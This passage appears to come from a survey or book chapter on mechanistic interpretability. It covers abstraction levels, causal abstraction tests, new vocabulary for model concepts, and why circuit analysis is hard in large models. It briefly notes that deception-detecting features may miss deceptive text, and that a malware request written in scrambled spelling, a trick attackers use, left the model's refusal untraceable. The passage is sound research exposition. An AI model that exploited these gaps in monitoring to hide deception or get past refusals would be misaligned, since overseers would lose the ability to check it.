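Sokol and Vogt therefore care more about where an explanation's information comes from than about when it is produced. If a program extracts one applicant's path from a huge decision tree after training, that path is as truthful as the tree itself, because it comes directly from the tree's structure. A surrogate such as LIME's has no such guarantee. Someone still has to choose what to extract. Steerling has more than 33,000 labelled concepts and can show a user only a few, so it ranks them by their total contribution to a passage. A concept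 that changed one crucial word might rank low.

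## What makes one explanation more abstract than another?

A more abstract explanation leaves out more of a model's low-level detail, but this definition is hard to apply. "The model rejected her because she belonged to a women's club" seems more abstract than a diagram of the 12 nodes that determine the closing quotation mark. But the sentence covers one decision, while the diagram covers every quoted string that the model completes. Researchers use "abstract" for at least three properties of an explanation, and these don't always occur together.

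### Unit, form and span

How abstract an explanation is depends partly on its unit of analysis, meaning the thing it is about. This can be a weight, a neuron, a feature, a concept such as "women's organisation", or a trait such as honesty. It also depends on the form the explanation takes, such as highlighted words, examples, rules or sentences. A third property is span, or how much behaviour the explanation covers, which may be a single token, a whole answer, a task that takes a model hundreds of steps, or a system in which several models pass work to each other.

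A method that describes activations in English instead of charts changes the form of the explanation, but may leave the unit and the span unchanged. For example, "This neuron becomes active at any quotation mark" is an ordinary English sentence about a very small unit. A chart that scores each word of a reply for honesty has a large unit, though its form is much like that of a saliency map.

An explanation can also have a wide span but small units. Suppose the employer now uses three models, one to read CVs, one to check references and one to write the letters, and the system rejects nearly every applicant with a long academic career. The cause might be a length limit rather than a bias against academics. If the software passes on only the first 4,000 tokens of each CV, and academics list their referees at the end, the referees are cut off. This detail would explain hundreds of rejections,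 but a researcher could miss it even after accurately highlighting the words that influenced every token of every letter.

### From highlighted words to general rules

In their 2021 survey, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar ordered ten forms of explanation roughly from least to most abstract. The table restates each one as a question about their film review classifier.

| Form | Covers | Question it answers |
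|---|---|---|
| Input features | One prediction | Which words mattered most? |
| Adversarial examples | One prediction | What would break the prediction? |
| Influential examples | One prediction | Which training reviews influenced it? |
| Counterfactuals | One prediction | What does the model treat as a valid opposite review? |
| Natural language | One prediction | What reason does a generated sentence give? |
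| Concepts | One class | Does film genre help to explain the label "positive"? |
| Vocabulary | Whole model | How does the model relate words to each other? |
| Ensemble | Whole model | Which reviews are representative of the model? |
| Linguistic information | Whole model | What grammatical information does the model use? |
| Rules | Whole model | Which general rules summarise part of its behaviour? |

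Highlighting can only pick out words in the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", such as "unfulfilling". An explanation written as a sentence can also describe what the review doesn't state, for example that disappointment outweighs praise for how the film looks.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expect more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but to reflect the model's behaviour less well. They consider this trade-off necessary because an explanation has to communicate the model to a human, and they think the right choice depends on the application and the audience. They also call their ordering by abstraction approximate. Global explanations are usually more abstract than local ones, but a printout of all the weights is global and arguably the least abstract explanation possible.

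Another weakness of the order is that it sorts explanations by span before form. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use the natural-language sentence as their example of a highly abstract explanation, yet the sentence ranks below a map of how the model relates individual words. This is apparently because the sentence explains one review, while the map covers the whole model.

The trade-off also seems too strong as a general rule, because leaving out a detail is different from getting it wrong. "A cash register adds numbers" is true, though it omits everything about how the machine works. Guided Backpropagation gives a score to every pixel, which is about as concrete as an explanation can be, yet it failed the original randomisation tests. More abstract explanations are harder to check, however. To test whether the word "unfulfilling" mattered, a researcher can delete it. Deleting the concept of disappointment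 is less straightforward, because she first has to find out which activations represent it, if any do.

### Marr's three levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply to neural networks a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that brain scientists have long used, and they illustrate it with a cash register. Marr separated three levels at which to explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does, which for the register is addition. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and which steps it follows. A register that uses decimal digits adds the rightmost column first and carries to the next, but it would need different steps if it used Roman numerals. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, which could be gears or silicon.

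He et al. give similar examples for grammar in a language model. A computational explanation says that the model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic explanation says that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb. An implementation explanation says that particular neurons encode whether the subject is singular.

They also apply the levels to deception. The computational questions include what would count as a lie for an AI system and which inputs lead a model to tell one. The algorithmic questions are how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. The implementation questions are which layers and attention heads are involved and whether they are concentrated in one place. They think researchers have worked mostly on implementation and neglected the computational level. This matters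 in practice because a researcher who trains a probe for deception can't label a model's repetition of a common myth until she has decided whether it is deception or a mistake.

Marr's levels differ from the ladder from weights to traits because all three levels can apply to the same small part of a network. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, has a function (match the opening mark), an algorithm (record the type of mark, then look it up) and an implementation (two neurons and an attention head).

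Researchers also disagree about where to draw the boundaries between levels. He et al. put neurons and circuits at the implementation level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves that level for the multiplication of weights and the hardware that performs it, about which people already know essentially everything. By that definition, a study of what neurons represent would seem to belong to the algorithmic level. Whether the field has concentrated too much on implementation therefore depends partly on how the implementation level is defined.

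The ladder of units also mixes two kinds of thing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for the property it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The ladder starts with neurons, which are possible vehicles, and ends with traits such as honesty, which are possible contents. In principle, one neuron could encode something as abstract as deception, and a thousand neurons together could encode a comma. A researcher who moves from neurons to concepts may therefore be looking for different contents without studying a larger part of the network.

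Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any of these as the real level. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly describes mechanisms as nested inside each other, and thinks practical considerations and stakeholders' interests determine where an explanation stops. This view of how to choose a level is persuasive, but an explanation can still be wrong about the network at whichever level a researcher chooses.

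### Testing whether an abstract account is true

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test a high-level account against a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the account as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable, one overrides its rule, for example by fixing its value. In its general form, the requirement is

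$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the account, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ takes $i$ to the matching intervention on the account, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the account's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same values as making the matching change in the account and running that.

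Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes this account of how:

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c.$$

The explanation and the network both give 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). This agreement is not evidence that the network computes $S$, because a network that added the numbers in another order would give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement behavioural faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the network's activations layer by layer.

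To test for $S$, the researcher takes (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the account, $S$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing the base's $S$ with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. She then makes the matching change in the network, using activation patching to copy the activation she believes carries $S$ from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the account passes the test. If it still outputs 6, she probably has the wrong activation, or the network doesn't compute $S$. If it outputs 15, the activation also carries information about $c$.

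Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a match as evidence for the account. The evidence is weak in this example because the activation might really hold $b + c$, which is 11 for the source. The network would then add the base's $a$ and output 1 + 11, which is also 12. Using (10, 5, 7) as the source would distinguish the two accounts, because the original predicts 15 + 3 = 18 and the rival predicts 1 + 12 = 13.

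Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the network's output matches the account's}}{\text{all interventions tested}}.$$

If the outputs match in 930 of 1,000 tests, the IIA is 93%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means the account abstracts the network exactly, and a lower IIA means it does so approximately.

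An average doesn't show where the account fails. The 70 mismatches could be scattered at random, or they could include every pair in which $S$ is above 50. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by looking for groups of inputs on which the account holds for every swap. A researcher could then say that the account is true for small sums, which is more useful than saying it is 93% true.

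A less accurate account is sometimes the better explanation. Suppose the network adds correctly except that it treats 7 + 3 as 9. An account that listed this exception would fit perfectly, but it would only include the error in its description of what the network does. "It computes $a + b$ and gets 7 + 3 wrong" explains why the output is an error. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can say a network *misrepresents* something only if they sometimes prefer a simpler, less accurate account.

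### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

The test assumes the researcher knows which activation to swap, but a trained network may not hold $S$ in any single neuron. Suppose neuron $p$ holds $S + c$, neuron $q$ holds $S - c$, and the output is $p$.

| | $p$ | $q$ | Average of $p$ and $q$ | Half their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

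The network outputs 15 if the researcher swaps $p$, and still outputs 6 if she swaps $q$. But the average of the two neurons equals $S$. If she changes the average from 3 to 9 and leaves half the difference at 3, $p$ becomes 12 and $q$ becomes 6, so the network outputs 12. Apart from a change of scale, she has rotated the axes by 45 degrees and swapped one of the new coordinates.

Distributed alignment search automates this. It trains a rotation of a layer's activations so that the network's outputs after a swap match the account's predictions. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work that applied it to a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, two diamonds match two smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same. The account has one variable for whether the objects in the left pair are the same and another for the right pair.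 The researchers found no sets of neurons that matched these variables, but they did find the variables after rotating the activations.

### When the map does the work

Training the map creates a risk that it will find a variable the network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible map instead of only rotations, they can map any network to any algorithm for the task it solves. This is the result on complex matching rules mentioned earlier.

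The proof needs five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep all the information about the input, and each possible output must be producible by some activation at every layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable, though they acknowledge that at least one fails in some settings.

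The adding network shows roughly why this makes the test uninformative. If a layer still contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, a flexible map can calculate $S$ from them, even if no later layer uses that sum. And if some activation makes the network output 12, the map can translate "$S$ is now 9" into that activation. The map would then be doing the addition that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with a flexible map, so it may not show where the network stores its variables. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

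The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps fitted the algorithm to models of all sizes. The IIA was 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training.

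These results are a serious problem for anyone who reports a high IIA from a flexible map without further checks, but they don't show that a map with high IIA can always be found in practice. For one account of the objects task, in which the network starts by copying the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. IIA was also low when the researchers tested the Pythia maps on names absent from the maps' training data.

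Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even accept that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because a researcher with the right map could use the algorithm to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. People nearly always want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair is the same, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. An account that fits only the cases used to find it gives no reason to trust its predictions about new ones.

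The two sides largely agree on this point, since Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should play a crucial role. The test with unseen names is a good example of how to check for it, because a map that had memorised its training data would fail.

Restricting the map, the simpler safeguard mentioned earlier, can miss some variables, because a rotation finds only those that the network stores along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks whose representations are clearly non-linear, but they knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a causal variable was stored that way. In the Pythia experiments, IIA with linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely than IIA with flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this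 as support for linear maps, but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites their result and uses only linear maps, partly because a researcher can then compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

### Do machine concepts need new words?

Even when an activation passes these tests, the researcher must still name what it represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words will often be wrong, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised experts and may have reflected a pattern that no human player had recognised. Researchers later extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero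 and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers coin new words for such concepts, and they think successful words have a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. They compare a complete mechanistic account of a network to the word for the chairs, and put behavioural testing at the opposite extreme. This comparison works for the unit of analysis, because a behavioural test ignores the network's internal parts, but not for span, because a single test result may concern only one input.

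Their best argument is that familiar names can bias researchers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as $\text{sentiment}_M$ for the machine's version, would remind researchers that the two probably differ. For example, the "bad food" score in the restaurant model discussed earlier also carried information about price. A new label wouldn't have revealed this, but it might have led someone to look for it.

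Hewitt and colleagues also tested a way to create new words. They added a token to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma and put it in prompts paired with a preferred and a rejected response. They trained only the new token's embedding, so the model behaved the same as before on prompts that didn't contain the word.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met these length requirements on the test prompts, but it met them much more often with the new word. Another new word, used to request varied answers, made Gemma's guesses far more varied when it was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 69\%$ chance.

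These two words communicate human wishes to the model. They are evidence that the method improves control, but they don't explain how the model works. A third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to humans. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" $\text{good}_M$ ones, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" $\text{good}_M$ ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not $\text{good}_M$, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

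This result is modest, because the researchers still had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary words, such as "effusive", to learn what $\text{good}_M$ meant. It is also unclear whether the new word refers to a concept that Gemma already used. Training may instead have found a vector that produces high-scoring answers in some other way, much as a flexible map can supply a variable that the network lacks. One could test this by looking for an activation shared by the word and Gemma's own scoring, and then intervening on it. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether it helps people communicate with the model.

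One of the four objections they answer is that models will come to share human concepts as they grow. They reply that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts. Superhuman ability alone doesn't prove this, since a calculator outperforms people at arithmetic without using any concepts foreign to us, so the AlphaZero research is better evidence.

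Another objection is that existing words are enough because people can combine them into descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but say that the descriptions would be too cumbersome. People without a word for "house" could describe one each time, but couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but a weaker claim than the paper's title, which says that understanding is impossible without them.

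Some researchers would prefer an exact account with no abstraction at all. Hewitt and colleagues ask where such an account would stop, since below the circuits there are individual units, then silicon, then atoms. This is a fair reply to someone who demands maximum detail, but a weaker one to someone who stops at circuits because that level is useful for their purpose, as Rabiza would allow. Hewitt and colleagues also say that mechanistic research only looks for human concepts in machines, but this overlooks sparse autoencoders, whose features come without labels.

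The remaining objection is that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this approach scales badly as models gain features and circuits, though they give no figures. They also point out that neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred neurons, and still can't explain its behaviour from the map.

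## Why is detailed analysis harder in larger models?

Hewitt and colleagues claimed that mechanistic analysis scales badly but gave no figures. Researchers have tried it on much larger models since 2022, and their results allow a rough check of that claim. The calculations that locate important components scale well, running on a model with 70 billion parameters much as they do on one with 100 million. The slow part is working out what those components represent and whether the account is missing anything.

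### The circuit that picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. It scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences.

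The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used a form of activation patching called path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes, and three of these classes do the main work:

- Duplicate token heads notice at the second "John" that the name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
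- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the score difference between the two names. But when they switched off all the name movers in the model, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads had done little copying before, so a search for heads that matter in the intact model would have missed them.

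The researchers therefore added a stricter test. Let $F$ be the average score difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should leave them performing about equally well, so

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could only try a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A program that built $K$ step by step to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, when $F$ for the intact model is only 3.56. Its sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

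A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did, but it did worse on the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Someone comparing the two circuits by performance alone would therefore have picked the less complete one.

The account did help the researchers predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this failure without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer, and they skipped some checks for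 lack of time.

Researchers still use this model and task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study GPT-2 small's mistakes on the same kind of sentence. One reason it gives for this choice is that a single-token answer makes success easy to score. Reusing the same model and task is sensible for developing a method, but it means much of the detailed evidence about circuits comes from a model released in 2019.

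### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tries circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. It studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how the model gets from the right answer to that answer's letter. A 7-billion-parameter version can't do this. It scored 26% when it had to name the letter, about chance, but 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers. The large model scored 68% and 65% on the same two measures.

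Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate all the direct contributions to the final score in parallel. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied these components' activations from a run on one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the correct letter for the first question.

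The researchers found it much harder to say what the heads represented. The most interesting ones attend to the correct letter and copy it. The researchers compressed the queries and keys of these heads into three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that the dimensions recorded an item's place in a list. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the labels are A, B, C and D or O, E, B and P. But with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. The heads seem to use position in the list together with something specific to the usual letters.

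Lieberum and colleagues called their results mixed. They studied only six topics that Chinchilla handles well and mainly traced the last steps of the circuit. They did not explain how Chinchilla knows the answer, which is what most people would want to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary that argues against this kind of research, says the study took months of intensive effort.

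### Reading 34 million features

Another drawback of circuits built from heads is that one head can do many unrelated jobs. Sparse autoencoders were meant to supply better units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. OpenAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 the same year.

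The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features. About 65% of them were "dead", meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. At one minute each, reading the remaining 11.7 million would take a person about 22 years without a break, or about a century of eight-hour days with weekends and holidays off. These features cover only one layer, in the middle of the model.

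Many features also take more than a minute to label correctly. The later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes a feature that activates on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. A reader in a hurry might label it "typos". But it also activates on the same mistake in two other programming languages and not in English prose, which suggests "typos in code". It activates on division by zero and other errors too, so the researchers interpreted it as representing a broad variety of errors in code.

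They then changed the feature's strength to see whether the model uses it. Turning the feature up made Claude 3 Sonnet report an error in a correct program. Turning it down made the model ignore a real error and give the output the program would have produced without the error. This is good evidence for the label, but checking it took a series of experiments, and the researchers suspect that many other features also represent errors in code.

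Larger dictionaries are also less efficient. In a dictionary of 4.2 million features, 35% were dead, leaving about 2.7 million live ones. The largest dictionary was eight times the size but had only about 4.3 times as many live features. All three dictionaries in the study explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so each may have missed up to 35% of it.

Readable features are not always the best tool for a given job. In March 2025, according to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. For example, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

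An ordinary probe has two advantages over an autoencoder for detecting harmful messages. It reads the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it is trained to find the direction that best separates harmful messages from harmless ones. An autoencoder may instead split harmful intent into separate features for malware, fraud and weapons, and have no feature for a new kind of harm.

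The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that this comparison favours probes. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and could label examples of it, whereas an autoencoder is most useful for finding things that nobody has thought to look for. The DeepMind result doesn't count against that use. But finding something unexpected in a dictionary requires reading a good deal of it, so the amount of reading matters most where the case for autoencoders is strongest.

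### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how they produce an answer. To address this, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built a replacement model, a copy of a language model with features in place of its MLPs.

To build it, they trained a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what it receives. Here each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

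$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{in}}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{out}}\, a^{k}.$$

The vector $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$'s features read, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of those features, $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output.

In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts, after the researchers had removed prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. A replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining particular answers, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as "error nodes". They also keep the attention patterns and normalisation exactly as they were in the original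 run. These corrections make the replacement's output match the original's, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The same is true of Steerling's exact three-part split.

With these parts fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5. An attribution graph is a drawing of all these contributions for one output token. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and a researcher sorts the nodes by hand into groups with related meanings.

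Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Causal abstraction requires this kind of swap, though the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

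Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of work, for prompts of only tens of words.

Some failures come from keeping the attention patterns fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. This is the induction circuit from the two-layer model described earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods explain it better. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945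 as correct.

Error nodes can also hide an important part of the model's computation. In one test, a user asked in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contains few such inputs, even though attackers use them.

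### Four obstacles, and how far automation helps

**The number of parts** is the obstacle that automation eases most. Programs already find candidate circuits and draw attribution graphs, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that does this for popular open-weight models. Language models can also label features. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used those explanations to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much more accurate for the features.

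Automated checks work better for some errors than for others. Templeton and colleagues could use Claude 3 Opus to judge whether text that activated a feature fitted its label. It is harder to test whether a feature activates on *all* the text that fits, because someone first has to collect such text without bias, and they had no rigorous way to do this on a large scale. They did check that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. But a test that uses only text on which a feature activates can't show that a "starts with S" feature fails on "short". Such gaps matter if people rely on a feature to detect deception, because it could fail to activate on some deceptive text.

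Automation helps less when **computation is spread over many parts**. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things, and that some representations may extend over several layers. Features were supposed to gather these pieces together, and to some extent they do. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the features tested had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers. But features also divide things that people regard as one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific.

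A program could group similar features automatically, but the right grouping depends on the question. Someone studying grammar may want all the "during" features in one group, while someone studying how the model writes about wars may want to separate them. Redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, also make analysis harder because testing every combination of parts takes too many runs.

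Using a program to label features faster doesn't reduce the error left by approximations, because error nodes can't be labeled. More computation does help. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss of their autoencoders, which includes the reconstruction error, fell predictably as they used more computation for training. But part of that computation goes into larger dictionaries, which contain more features to read, including more specific ones.

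A replacement model may also reach the right activations by a different route from the original, and good reconstruction can't rule this out. To measure this error, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected copy and made the matching changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Automating the analysis would make it faster, but would not remove these errors if it relied only on the graph.

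Circuits that explain one token are poorly suited to explaining behaviour that extends over thousands. A 300-token reply has 300 attribution graphs, and if each takes two hours to read, the whole set would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Models that reason at length write far more than 300 tokens. A program could produce all the graphs and perhaps summarise them, but the result would still explain individual tokens rather than the reply's argument.

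One result suggests that analyzing a single well-chosen token can sometimes explain more of the output than that token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them there changed the ending. The graph for the last word therefore revealed a plan for the whole line. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, and a line of verse is much shorter than the output from an hour of work on a software project.

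Automated analysis also needs checking, and published circuits are a doubtful test of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit that picks a name in GPT-2 small. The answer correctly lists name movers and S-inhibition heads, but it refers to the heads "reported" in earlier work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues did that work at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An automated analyst could evidently produce much of this description from memory, without examining the network. A fairer test would use a model whose circuits nobody has published, or one built to contain a known mechanism.

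### Is size the cause, or complexity?

The Chinchilla study is the best evidence that size alone is a limited problem. The model is 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, yet 45 of its 5,200 components accounted for most of the last steps of its task. The comparison makes Chinchilla's mechanism look simpler than it is, because the study left out the model's knowledge of the answers, while Wang and colleagues traced their task from input to output. Still, the study shows that a large model can use few components for a narrow task.

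Size can't explain why some analyses of a single model succeed and others fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same number of parameters when its graphs explained "Austin" as when they failed to explain "Sally". The graphs failed on "Sally" because that answer depended mainly on attention, which the method doesn't explain. Neither task is complicated, so the failure came from a limit of the method rather than the complexity of the behaviour.

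Small models can also be hard to analyse. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves, and researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

Some evidence does point to size. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, and again found that only a few heads directly affected which name it chose. But some of those heads didn't attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism for the same sentences. To separate size from complexity, researchers would have to repeat this comparison for several behaviours across whole families of models. They can't do it for every behaviour, because small models lack many of the ones people care about. Lieberum and colleagues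 had to use the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla because the 7-billion version couldn't name the right letter. (They suspect the reason is that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and not that the task is inherently hard.)

AI Frontiers also argues that because the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, an explanation that fits in a paragraph has to leave almost everything out. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same things. This argument works for explanations of a whole model but not of a single behaviour, since a description of how a model closes quotation marks doesn't have to cover the rest of its weights. The article argues more convincingly that short explanations leave out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. For example, the simple account of Chinchilla's behaviour, based on a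 place in a list, failed when the labels were unfamiliar random letters.

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This could happen even if no single circuit became harder to analyse. A larger model can do more things, and if each takes a few hours or months to explain, new behaviours will appear faster than researchers can explain them.

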